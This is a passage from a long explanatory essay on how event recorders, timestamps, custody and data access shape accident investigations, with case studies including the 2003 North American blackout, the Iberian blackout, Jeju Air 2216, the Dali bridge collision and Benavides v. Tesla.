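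The sampling interval is the time between one reading of a signal and the next. If a recorder reads a valve's position once a second and first reads it as closed at 12:00:04, the valve closed between 12:00:03 and 12:00:04. Sampling can therefore make a time stamp late but never early. A change that reverses between two readings, such as a relay opening for a fifth of a second, may leave no entry.

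Clock error and sampling delay add up. Suppose the clock is within 0.1 seconds of UTC, the recorder samples once a second, and an entry is stamped 12:00:04.0. The event happened between 12:00:02.9 and 12:00:04.1. The extra digits in a stamp with three decimal places mean little if nobody has checked the clock since installation.

### Putting two records in order

Suppose a recorder in the control room stamps a valve-closing command at 12:00:03.2, accurate to within 0.5 seconds. Another recorder, beside the valve, stamps the closure at 12:00:03.0, accurate to within 0.1 seconds.

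| Event | Recorded time | Earliest possible time | Latest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to close | 12:00:03.2 | 12:00:02.7 | 12:00:03.7 |
| Valve closed | 12:00:03.0 | 12:00:02.9 | 12:00:03.1 |

At face value, the valve closed 0.2 seconds before anybody told it to. But the two ranges overlap, so the closure could have come anywhere from 0.8 seconds before the command to 0.4 seconds after it. For two stamps *t*₁ and *t*₂ with possible errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, the order is certain only if

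|*t*₁ − *t*₂| > *e*₁ + *e*₂

To establish the order of events, the time stamps must differ by more than the two clock errors combined. Here they differ by 0.2 seconds, and the errors add up to 0.6 seconds. A perfect clock at the valve would reduce the total only to 0.5 seconds, so it makes more sense to improve the clock in the control room.

An auditor can sometimes determine the order from an event that both devices recorded. Suppose a voltage dip a few seconds later is stamped 12:00:08.5 in the control room's record and 12:00:08.0 in the valve's. The control room's clock was therefore about 0.5 seconds ahead. On the valve's clock, the command came at 12:00:02.7, which is 0.3 seconds before the closure. If rounding to the nearest tenth is the only remaining error, each of the four stamps could be off by 0.05 seconds, or 0.2 seconds in total, so the command came 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before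 the closure.

This works because the clocks hardly drift in five seconds. A dip from the week before would be much less useful, since a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million can gain or lose 12 seconds in a week.

Knowing for certain that a command came before a valve closed doesn't show that the command closed it. If the valve takes at least a second to close but was shut less than a second after the command, it was already moving when the command went out, and the auditor has to look for another cause.

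When two entries are in the same recorder, their entry numbers give the order in which it stored them, whatever its clock showed. The events themselves may have happened in a different order if the recorder reads one signal a hundred times a second and the other only once a second.

An operator who can set the clock can make a late shutdown look punctual. A recorder should therefore log every clock change, with the time before and after it. External anchors help establish when entries were written, even if the clock is wrong. If a regulator received a digest of the log at 13:00, the entries it covers existed by then. The regulator can also send the recorder a random number at 12:00 for inclusion in the hash chain. The recorder could not have computed the digests that follow the number before receiving it. An entry between the random number and the 13:00 digest was therefore written within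 that hour, although the event it describes could be older.

### Seven minutes apart in 2003

On August 14, 2003, the largest blackout in North American history left up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. As a blackout spreads, each power line that disconnects shifts its load onto others, so the order of disconnections is a large part of the explanation. The loss of line A could have overloaded line B only if A disconnected first.

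The grid's recorders often could not establish the order of events. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* notes that some simultaneous events were time-stamped up to seven minutes apart. Robertson and Boston write that clocks differed by several minutes between control areas, and that reconstructing the sequence of events took three months.

Recommendation 28 of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) called for time-synchronized data recorders. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, lists that recommendation in the background to PRC-002, its standard on recording disturbances. Version 2 of the standard requires the clocks behind fault records and sequence-of-events records to be within 2 milliseconds of UTC (Dagle, 2021, *Electric Power Applications of Wide Area Time Synchronized Measurements*).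 If time stamps from two such clocks differ by more than 4 milliseconds, they show which event came first. One cycle of a 60-hertz grid lasts about 17 milliseconds, and circuit breakers usually need a few cycles to open, so this accuracy is enough to order most of the steps in a blackout.

The limit applies only to the clock, not to other delays in stamping. If a recorder waits 5 milliseconds to make sure a contact has stopped bouncing, its stamps may be 5 milliseconds late even with a perfect clock. The clock also needs a continuous time signal, usually from satellites. If the antenna fails, a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million can be 2 milliseconds off after 100 seconds. Better oscillators stay accurate much longer, but each entry should still show whether the clock was synchronized at the time.

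Control rooms work to a much looser timing standard. *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Goldstein, 2018) puts the accuracy their monitoring systems require at one to three seconds. An investigator comparing an operator's command in the control room's log with a breaker opening in a substation's record can therefore face the same problem as with the valve, even if the substation's clock is highly accurate.

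NERC does not require a recorder at every point on the grid. In its *PRC-002-5 Technical Rationale* (2023), it argues that full coverage is neither practical nor necessary for analyzing a widespread disturbance, and that grid companies should choose the most useful locations. That seems reasonable for large disturbances but is less helpful to an auditor who needs to know what one particular breaker did.

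PRC-002-5, reproduced in the Coordonnateur de la fiabilité's *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026), excludes solar farms, batteries and other sources that connect to the grid through inverters. PRC-028 covers them instead. EPRI's *IEEE 2800 and PRC-028 DME Requirements for IBRs* (2024) gives PRC-028's limits on time-stamp error as 1 millisecond for measurements of the whole plant and 100 milliseconds for individual units. The limit for units is looser because it is hard to distribute a clock signal inside the plant. If two units disconnect less than 200 milliseconds apart (12 cycles at 60 Hz), their time stamps may not show which disconnected first.

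### Missing fault records in Spain

On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes an expert panel of 49 members, chaired by two people from grid operators the blackout had not affected. The panel's final report, published in March 2026, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that caused fast voltage increases and a cascade of generators disconnecting.

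The panel investigating the 28 April grid incident in Spain and Portugal could not explain why some generating units disconnected. The cause was impossible to identify "due to missing or no fault recordings", according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026). When asked, the units' owners cited a lack of fault record data.

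Protective equipment should disconnect a generator if the voltage gets dangerously high, but a wrong setting can make it act too early. A record of the disconnection alone doesn't show whether the grid's high voltage forced the generator off or the generator disconnected too early and helped to spread the blackout. A fault record would have shown the voltage at the generator when it disconnected.

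Fault recorders commonly store a short stretch of measurements only when a reading crosses a preset limit. If the limit is badly chosen, the recorder can run normally through a disturbance and store nothing. A later disturbance can also overwrite a stored record before anyone downloads it.

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel got the data it needed from Portugal and France in good time, but had significant difficulty getting high-quality data from several distributors and generating companies in Spain. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the grid also had too few synchronized measurement units for a full reconstruction of the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout. In these accounts, the main problem is missing records, whereas a major problem in 2003 was unsynchronized clocks. ENTSO-E (2026) calls for better monitoring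 and closer exchange of data.

### Recorders that fail with the equipment

Emergencies often disable the recorder along with the equipment it monitors. If both share a power supply, an electrical failure stops the recording just as the important events begin. Fire, impact or water can destroy the memory. A recorder that survives and keeps running may overwrite its data from the emergency with hours of data from stopped equipment.

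On December 29, 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, landed on its belly at Muan International Airport in South Korea and hit an embankment supporting a navigation antenna. The crash killed 179 people. The flight data and cockpit voice recorders stopped at 8:58:50 a.m., 4 minutes and 7 seconds before the impact, according to the investigators' preliminary report as described by The Korea Times (2025). SBS News' *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash* adds that the aircraft was then at 498 feet, about 1.1 nautical miles from the runway, and that the pilots declared an emergency just afterward.

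The preliminary report did not explain why both recorders stopped at the same moment. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* calls a complete loss of electrical power the prominent theory, partly because the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts stopped at the same time.

Investigators used other evidence to reconstruct part of the missing period. They estimated the aircraft's speed at 374 km/h when it touched down, 280 km/h just before the embankment and 232 km/h on impact (Paik, 2026, *Jeju Air jet in deadly crash*). They also had video of the landing.

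These sources show how the aircraft moved but not which controls the pilots used. The landing gear was up, for example, but a video can't show whether the pilots left the gear lever alone or moved it and the gear didn't extend. The lever's position in the wreckage might help, although the impact could have moved it. The pilots' conversation during those four minutes is probably permanently lost.

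The containership Dali lost only 55 seconds of sensor data when its low-voltage power failed as it approached the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on March 26, 2024. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) reports that the power failed at 1:25:00 a.m. The voyage data recorder stopped storing sensor data at 1:25:03 and resumed at 1:25:58, when an electrician restored the power by hand. During the gap, an internal battery kept the recorder's bridge microphones working, and the ship's identification system, which had its own standby power, continued to broadcast position, speed, heading and rate of turn. Investigators could therefore trace the ship's path as its distance from the bridge fell from about 3,200 feet to 2,430.

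The investigators had no recording of the rudder's position. Early in the gap, the second mate and the helmsman told the pilot that the ship still had steering. At 1:25:47 the helmsman reported that he had the helm hard over to port. But none of the steering pumps had power, so the rudder could not move. The audio preserved evidence of the command, but the investigators had to infer from the state of the electrical system that the rudder had not responded.

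A battery for the recorder would have saved the heading, speed and position data, because the instruments that supplied them still had power. According to the NTSB, no backup supply for the recorder could have preserved the rudder's position or certain alarms.

At 1:27:04 a second blackout cut both the high-voltage and low-voltage supply on the Dali. The recorder kept storing sensor data because the emergency generator had connected at 1:26:10 and could power it. The ship hit the bridge at 1:29:09, and the bridge collapsed.

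A two-minute battery would have been enough backup for the sensor data during the two blackouts, because the emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect. The IMO standard for ship recorders requires two hours of backup power for bridge audio but none for sensor data. The NTSB has recommended that the US Coast Guard propose a new IMO requirement to record mandatory data from any system that stays powered during a blackout.

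### Backup power, longer loops and second copies

A ten-minute battery could have run both of Jeju Air 2216's recorders through the missing four minutes. It would have preserved cockpit voices if the microphones were on the same battery. The flight data would have been patchier, because many sensors and the computers that collect their readings would also have needed power. A designer with a limited battery should therefore start with signals that nothing else can replace, such as the positions of the pilots' controls, rather than the aircraft's path, which radar or video can often show.

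Batteries also lose capacity with age, and a dead one goes unnoticed as long as the main supply works. Someone has to disconnect the main supply from time to time and check that recording continues.

Preventing overwriting takes a larger memory or a faster response from the people on the scene. For years, the United States required cockpit voice recorders to keep only two hours of sound. A recorder with that capacity erases the whole flight if it stays powered for two hours after landing. In January 2024 a door plug came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282 in the air, and investigators never got the cockpit recording. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* that this loss prompted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to issue a safety alert in July 2026 on preserving recordings after an accident.

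The FAA has also lengthened the cockpit voice recorder loop to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, under a rule in force since February 2, 2026. The table's dates come from AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft*. Congress set the first one in a 2024 law.

| Newly built aircraft | 25-hour recorder required if built from |
|---|---|
| Airliners under the FAA's main airline rules, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | May 16, 2025 |
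| Aircraft with up to 29 seats, 27 tonnes or heavier | February 2, 2027 |
| Aircraft with up to 29 seats, under 27 tonnes | February 2, 2029 |

AVweb puts the extra cost at up to about $5,209 per aircraft. The rule does not cover aircraft already in service. The NTSB wanted them included, but FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline for smaller aircraft* reports that the FAA pointed to a separate retrofit requirement in the 2024 law. The FAA estimated that 23,300 aircraft would need new recorders, while the NTSB estimated 13,500. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *FAA Adopts 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Requirement for New Aircraft* (2026) gives 2030 as the retrofit deadline, so many older aircraft may keep their two-hour recorders for several more years.

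A 25-hour loop gives an airline most of a day, even after a long flight, to switch off the recorder before it records over the flight. The longer loop would not have helped at Muan, where the recorders stopped before the events that investigators wanted to hear.

A second recorder in a different place can protect the record if one memory is destroyed. A ship, for example, can keep one copy in a fixed capsule and another in a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. But two recorders on the same power supply can fail together. Jeju Air 2216's two recorders, which held different data, stopped at the same instant, and a duplicate of either one on the same supply would probably have stopped too.

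Sending data off the vehicle protects it from fire and water and puts a copy out of the operator's reach, but the source still needs power. Receivers around Baltimore could follow the Dali because its transmitter had standby power, while Jeju Air 2216's broadcasts stopped when its recorders did. A plant that sends its records to a regulator over the internet should therefore put the recorder, the network equipment and the most important sensors on the same backup supply.

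### Sequence numbers and heartbeat records

Backup power and extra copies make gaps rarer, but an auditor still has to notice the gaps that remain. If a recorder stores an entry only when an event occurs, several days without entries could mean either that the site was quiet or that the recorder was broken.

Sequence numbers show when entries are missing from the middle of a record, as the counter numbers in Keutguda's register do. The controller that sends the messages has to assign the numbers. If the recorder numbers messages as they arrive, and only 811, 812 and 815 reach it, 815 becomes 813 and the gap disappears. Restarts cause a similar problem if the numbering begins again at 1, so the controller should also count its restarts in memory that survives a power cut. Like a hash chain without an external anchor, sequence numbers alone don't reveal that entries have been removed from the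 end.

The recorder writes a heartbeat record every *t* seconds, even if nothing has happened, so the start of a gap is known to within *t* seconds. If the last heartbeat before the gap came at time *L*, the recorder stopped after *L* and no later than *L* + *t*, because a working recorder would have written another heartbeat by then.

Suppose a recorder writes a heartbeat every 10 seconds. The last one before a gap is at 14:05:20 and the next is at 14:07:50. The recorder stopped between 14:05:20 and 14:05:30, when the next heartbeat was due. If it waits up to 10 seconds after a restart before writing its first heartbeat, it restarted between 14:07:40 and 14:07:50, so the gap lasted between 130 and 150 seconds. Other entries can narrow these ranges. For example, if it logged a pump starting at 14:05:27, the recorder stopped within the next three seconds.

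A shorter interval between heartbeats gives tighter limits but uses more memory. At 64 bytes each, one heartbeat a second takes up about 5.5 megabytes a day and fills a gigabyte in six months, while one a minute would take about 30 years to fill it. On a recorder that overwrites its oldest data, frequent heartbeats could overwrite the entries they are meant to support, so the recorder should keep heartbeats in a separate part of the memory.

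Heartbeats also need the same cryptographic protection as other entries, or an operator could fill a gap with invented ones. Sending each heartbeat to an outside party as it is written makes this harder, because that party notices when heartbeats stop arriving. They could stop because of a power failure, a broken network link or someone pulling a plug.

Heartbeats don't show what happened during a gap, however short the interval between them. A valve that was open at both 14:05:20 and 14:07:50 may have stayed open throughout or closed for two minutes in between. If each heartbeat also included the valve's operation count, and the counter kept working during the gap, an auditor could tell how many times the valve moved but not when.

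A regular heartbeat shows only that the recorder was running, and a running recorder can miss an important event. After the accident, investigators on the Dali recreated the first blackout by pulling a loose wire out of its terminal. Two circuit breakers opened at once and the low-voltage supply failed, but the investigators found no record of a trip in the event logs of the relays that protect the high-voltage switchboard. A heartbeat in those logs would have continued without interruption.

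## Who holds the recorder and who can read it

A recorder that survives an accident holds only binary numbers. Someone has to remove it, copy its memory and decode the numbers before anyone can use them. Custody means control over the recorder and its data from the incident to the end of the analysis. Whoever has custody may still be unable to read the data. In a Florida lawsuit described below, the police kept a car's computer for five years without obtaining its most important file, while the company that knew how to read the file said it had no copy.

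### From the scene to the published finding

The first job at the scene is to stop the recorder from overwriting its memory, usually by cutting its power. The operator's staff often arrive first, so they have the best opportunity to leave the power on, through neglect or on purpose. Investigators write down the time, the seal numbers and who was present, and everyone who later takes over the recorder signs for it. A missing signature makes tampering harder to rule out, but doesn't prove it.

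Nobody should switch on the recorder to test it, because even a recorder that starts normally can write new entries over old ones. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, advises investigators not to open or power up a recorder, or copy the original recording, before the formal read-out, because of the risk of damage.

In the laboratory, a technician reads the memory through a device that blocks writing, makes an exact copy and computes a cryptographic digest of the copy. If every party receives the digest at once, nobody can later alter the copy without the others noticing. But a matching digest doesn't show that the technician copied everything, because a technician who selects the wrong memory size can get a valid digest of only half the data.

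A recommendation listed by the UK Civil Aviation Authority calls for checking that the quantity and quality of the recovered data are right for the recorder's data rate and part number. For example, 25 hours at 256 twelve-bit words a second should fill about 34.6 megabytes. If the file is only 17.3 megabytes, either half the recording is missing or the assumed data rate is wrong.

The next step is to decode the stored values. Suppose a locomotive's recorder stores brake pressure as a whole number, and the manufacturer's document gives 0.05 psi per step. A stored value of 1,640 then means 82 psi. If the document is out of date and the correct figure is 0.04, the pressure was 65.6 psi. Checking the digest can't reveal this error because the stored number is correct. A manufacturer could hide a weak brake by giving the wrong figure, though an outdated document is a more likely cause of the error.

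A calibration check tests the sensor. If a technician applies 70 psi and the decoded reading is 76, the sensor reads 6 psi too high at that pressure. If an accident destroys the sensor, investigators have to rely on the operator's maintenance records, which may list a check that nobody carried out.

Investigators decide what to publish. A graph that starts a minute too late can mislead readers even if every point on it is accurate. Publishing the decoded data with the conversion formulas lets other people check what the graph left out. Where privacy or trade secrets prevent this, experts for the opposing parties can at least examine the full file.

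### Custody under ICAO Annex 13

Aviation separates custody from technical expertise. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, summarizes them. Each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The state where the accident happened must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody.

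The state that conducts the investigation must arrange for the flight recorders to be read out without delay, according to a paragraph quoted in ICAO's training slides. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline can help, but they work under the investigating authority's control.

Many countries have no suitable laboratory and send their recorders abroad, which adds another handover. During the pandemic, ICAO's *Delay in read out* suggested that representatives of the two states meet airside at the arrival airport, so that the person bringing the recorder could fly home without entering the country and spending 14 days in quarantine. CARC's guidance allows the foreign laboratory to keep the original or a copy until the investigation ends, if the laboratory's security is good enough. The guidance also says the laboratory should be able to comment on the final report, in case the investigators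 have overlooked a peculiarity of the recorder.

Independence from the airline and the manufacturer doesn't help much if the state has something to hide. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, the Soviet Union secretly recovered the recorders and kept them for years. When ICAO reopened its inquiry, it took charge of the read-out. According to its interim report, ICAO (1993), it named Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States as observers and wrote to them in December 1992 with the dates and procedures. Observers make it harder to falsify a read-out, but these observers could not show what had happened to the recorders while the Soviet Union held them.

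### When investigators need the manufacturer to decode the data

Under this arrangement, an authority with full custody of the recorder may still need the manufacturer's formulas to understand the data. In September 1989, a USAir Boeing 737-400 ran off the runway at New York's La Guardia Airport during a rejected takeoff, and two passengers died. The NTSB asked the airline for a list of the recorded parameters and the formulas for converting them. The airline didn't have this documentation on hand because it used an automated read-out process developed by the recorder's manufacturer. The investigators had to ask the manufacturer, which supplied a partial list.

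The *FDR Read-out Study* (2005) by the BEA, France's accident investigators, notes that read-outs in France and elsewhere often reveal a variety of problems.

Independent laboratories can reduce investigators' dependence on the manufacturer. CARC considers the manufacturer's standard replay equipment and software inadequate for investigations. It wants a laboratory to be able to take apart a badly damaged recorder and read the original memory without the manufacturer's copying device. That gives investigators the raw numbers, but they still need to know what each one represents.

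They can test the manufacturer's answer against other records. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) lists several, including airlines' quick access recorders, radar, radio recordings and the memory inside individual aircraft systems. If the decoded airspeed is 140 knots with a 20-knot headwind, radar should show a ground speed of about 120 knots. They can also compare measurements within the same file. If the recorded altitude falls by 1,000 feet in a minute, the recorded descent rate should be about 1,000 feet a minute, although both values may come from the same sensor and share its errors.

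These comparisons work well for speed, height and other quantities that something outside the recorder also measured. They are much less useful for a value that exists only in the manufacturer's software, such as a flag showing that the autopilot had rejected a command. Investigators may have to run the same software on a test bench with the same inputs to see whether it produces the same flag. They need the manufacturer's equipment for this, and they should verify that the software version matches the one from the accident.

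### One detector for the IAEA and the plant

At some nuclear plants, the IAEA and the operator share measuring equipment because a second detector can be expensive, take up scarce space and expose more workers to radiation during maintenance. But the operator needs the data to run the plant, while the IAEA needs data that the operator can't falsify.

Suppose the operator and the IAEA both want the readings of a neutron detector beside a channel that spent fuel passes through. A splitter close to the detector sends the signal down two electrically isolated branches, so a false signal on the operator's branch can't reach the IAEA's. The IAEA's branch goes into a sealed cabinet, where a module signs each reading with a key that the operator doesn't have, much as the agency's electronic seals protect their own logs. The operator receives the other branch unencrypted and can use it immediately.

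Anyone who can reach the cable between the detector and the splitter can feed the same false signal to both sides. The detector, splitter and connecting cable therefore need seals, and a camera can show whether someone has moved the detector or put shielding in front of it. The agency also has to test the detector with a radioactive source of known strength that the operator did not supply.

Comparing the two copies helps locate a fault. If the operator's log shows 1,240 counts for a given minute and the IAEA's shows 900, the fault is in one of the branches or the equipment it feeds. If both show 900 during a test that should produce 1,240, the fault is in the detector or something else before the splitter.

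The added equipment must not disturb the operator's production, and the data may disclose how much the plant produces. Sharing the data also poses a risk for the IAEA, because an operator who sees every reading can learn how much material could pass the detector without noticeably changing the readings. The agency can respond by withholding another measurement from the operator.

### Benavides v. Tesla

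The Florida lawsuit shows what can happen when the company with the most to lose also runs the main archive. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

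The evidence dispute was over a file Tesla calls a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer compiles the file after a crash and sends it to Tesla. The company can then produce a video of what the car's systems detected and commanded.

According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the car immediately uploaded its snapshot, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service center for a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. A technician downloaded some data, told him it was corrupted, and later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, which held the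 snapshot. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. The plaintiffs' forensic expert, Alan Moore, warned that switching on the unit could start automatic processes, such as a software update, that put the snapshot at risk.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued, and in May 2023 they began asking Tesla for the crash data. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched its indexes by the identification numbers of the computer and the trip, found no snapshot under either, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

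In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the control units from the Highway Patrol. A joint inspection in October gave Tesla more log data but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire file from the Autopilot unit's data and found that Tesla had received it after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui credit a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data within minutes of opening a forensic copy on his laptop. Because he used a copy, a mistake could not have destroyed the original. Deletion often removes only a computer's reference to a file, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them.

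The plaintiffs told the court that Tesla had steered the police away from the snapshot, tried to delete it from its servers and later tried to overwrite the car's copy. They asked for a default judgment, which would have decided the case without a trial on liability. Tesla admitted having the data from the start but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She refused the default judgment and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video.

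The recovered data, which both sides used at trial, could show what the car had detected and when, but not who was responsible for acting on it. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Before the trial, the plaintiffs had also argued that logs Tesla produced late showed the radar detecting the parked SUV from more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the car had failed to warn him.

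Each side could also choose which part of the log to describe. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records an alert 66 seconds before the crash and then only a visual alert when Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact. Both can be accurate if most of Tesla's five warnings came in the first nine of its 75 seconds.

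In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because of the accusations about the data. According to its motion, the judge had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge refused to set the verdict aside.

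The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. Tesla argues that the verdict should be vacated because McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that there were defects and that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

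Even if the judge was right that nobody meant to hide anything, the plaintiffs didn't get the data until a few months before the trial, and they got it because the police had kept the hardware. If the car had sent its owner or a regulator a receipt, containing a digest of the snapshot and Tesla's confirmation, the plaintiffs could have challenged the company's failed search in 2023.

### Access rules for vehicle data

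After a fatal Tesla crash in California in 2018, investigators could not read the car's proprietary data without Tesla's help, Fortune (2018) reported. Regulators have since made some automated-driving records easier to read, but their rules cover only part of the data a car stores.

UN Regulation 157 sets approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving under certain conditions. It requires a record of whether the system or the driver was in charge. In the United States, 49 CFR 563 governs what a car's event data recorder stores, and the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 governs who may read that data.

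| | UN Regulation 157 | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Activation and deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency maneuvers and failures, with date and time | Speed, brake use and other measurements around a crash |
| How to read the record | Through a standard electronic interface, with the manufacturer's instructions | With a tool that the manufacturer must make commercially available |
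| Who may read it | National or regional law decides | The owner or lessee; others need consent, a court order or another legal exception |

The UN regulation is better suited to establishing whether a person or a computer was driving. But its time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and it does not require camera images or the software's planned path. The American rule does not require those either, so Tesla could comply with it without selling a tool that reads snapshots. The UN regulation would not have helped in the Benavides case even if the United States had applied it, because it does not cover systems that the driver must supervise.

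### Reasons for limiting access

Privacy is the most familiar reason to restrict who can read a record. A car's record can reveal where its owner goes, and a cockpit recording may contain a pilot's last words. US law therefore bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio, though it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. An outside auditor who has only the transcript can't check it against the audio or listen for the click of a switch that the transcriber missed. Letting the auditor hear the recording in a secure room solves most of this problem without making the audio public.

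Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Detailed logs can help a competitor copy the software or an intruder attack it. But if the format is secret, the auditor must accept the manufacturer's decoding. The manufacturer can share the format and formulas with the auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis.

SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes Annex 13 as stating that investigations exist to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame or liability. Candid reporting is also a concern, because pilots and mechanics may say less if they could lose their jobs for it. Annex 13 therefore restricts the release of cockpit recordings from the moment of the accident, and of other investigation records from when the authority takes control of them, according to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023). Both protections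 continue after the final report. A national authority can still allow disclosure if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm.

IFALPA goes further and opposes any use of onboard recordings outside accident and incident investigations. That position would deny injured people and their families evidence they may need in court, as the plaintiffs in Florida needed the snapshot.

The argument for confidentiality is much stronger for what people say than for what sensors measure. A mechanic who fears punishment may keep quiet about a mistake, but a pressure sensor gives the same reading whether or not a court will see it. But the operator might respond to wider access by fitting fewer sensors, so a rule that opens machine data to auditors must also specify which signals the operator has to record.

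## What an outside auditor can reconstruct after an incident

After an accident, an auditor usually has several partial records from different devices. Some are damaged, some are held by people who won't release them, and some copy the same faulty signal. The auditor can easily settle on an explanation early and interpret the other records to fit it, so the order of work matters.

### From a list of records to a list of explanations

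The auditor should list the records that ought to exist before examining the ones the operator provided. Wiring diagrams, regulations and manufacturers' documents show which devices monitored the equipment. If the list is based only on the operator's records, the auditor won't notice what the operator left out.

The auditor next puts the available records on one timeline. Events that two devices captured help to correct their clocks, and each entry should show its remaining timing error. For every command, the auditor then looks for a response within the time the equipment normally takes. A missing response suggests a failure, and one that comes too quickly suggests a false signal, as at Balasore.

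Physical evidence, such as wreckage and fluid samples, doesn't depend on the recorder's wiring, so it can expose an error that several records share. But it mostly shows the state of things after the accident, and an impact can move a lever, so the lever's final position may not be where the operator left it.

The audit ends with a list of the explanations that remain possible. An auditor can safely rule out an explanation only if it conflicts with evidence that would be reliable even if the explanation were true. At Balasore, the train's speed record met this condition, but the station's data logger did not. Often two or more explanations remain, and the auditor should report all of them, even if one looks much more likely.

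### Air India 171: the recorded data

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787-8 bound for London crashed into a medical college hostel moments after takeoff from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The main public source is the *Preliminary Report* that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau released a month later.

The aircraft carried two similar recorders, each storing both flight data and cockpit sound. The one in the tail ran on the main electrical system, while the forward one also had a backup power supply. The tail recorder was too badly damaged for investigators to read its memory. They mounted the forward recorder's memory in an identical undamaged unit from the NTSB and recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of sound. They therefore have a full record of the short flight, but no second copy to check it against.

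| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| About 08:08:42 | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterward, the two engines' fuel switches change from RUN to CUTOFF, about one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | Both engines are below minimum idle speed, and an emergency turbine starts to supply hydraulic power |
| About 08:08:52 | Engine 1's switch changes back to RUN |
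| 08:08:56 | Engine 2's switch changes back to RUN |
| About 08:09:05 | One of the pilots makes a mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

The switch positions are the commands here, and the engine speeds and exhaust temperatures show their effect. Both engines slowed after the switches changed to CUTOFF. After the switches returned to RUN, the exhaust temperatures rose, which indicated that both engines had relit. Engine 1 began to recover, but engine 2 kept losing speed despite repeated injections of fuel. The recording ends 19 seconds after the first switch returned to RUN.

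Airport cameras provided evidence from outside the aircraft. They showed that the emergency turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airstream, deployed just after liftoff and that the aircraft lost height before it crossed the airport wall. The mayday call is also in the air traffic control recording, at 08:09:05, so investigators can use it to compare that recording's clock with the aircraft recorder's.

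The one-second gap recorded between the switch changes may not be the actual gap. If the recorder reads both switches together once a second, the changes could have been almost simultaneous or almost two seconds apart. Nearly simultaneous changes would fit a single fault that affected both switches, while a longer gap would fit someone moving one and then the other. The preliminary report doesn't give the sampling rate, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the recorded gap supports either explanation.

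### What the wreckage and the voices add

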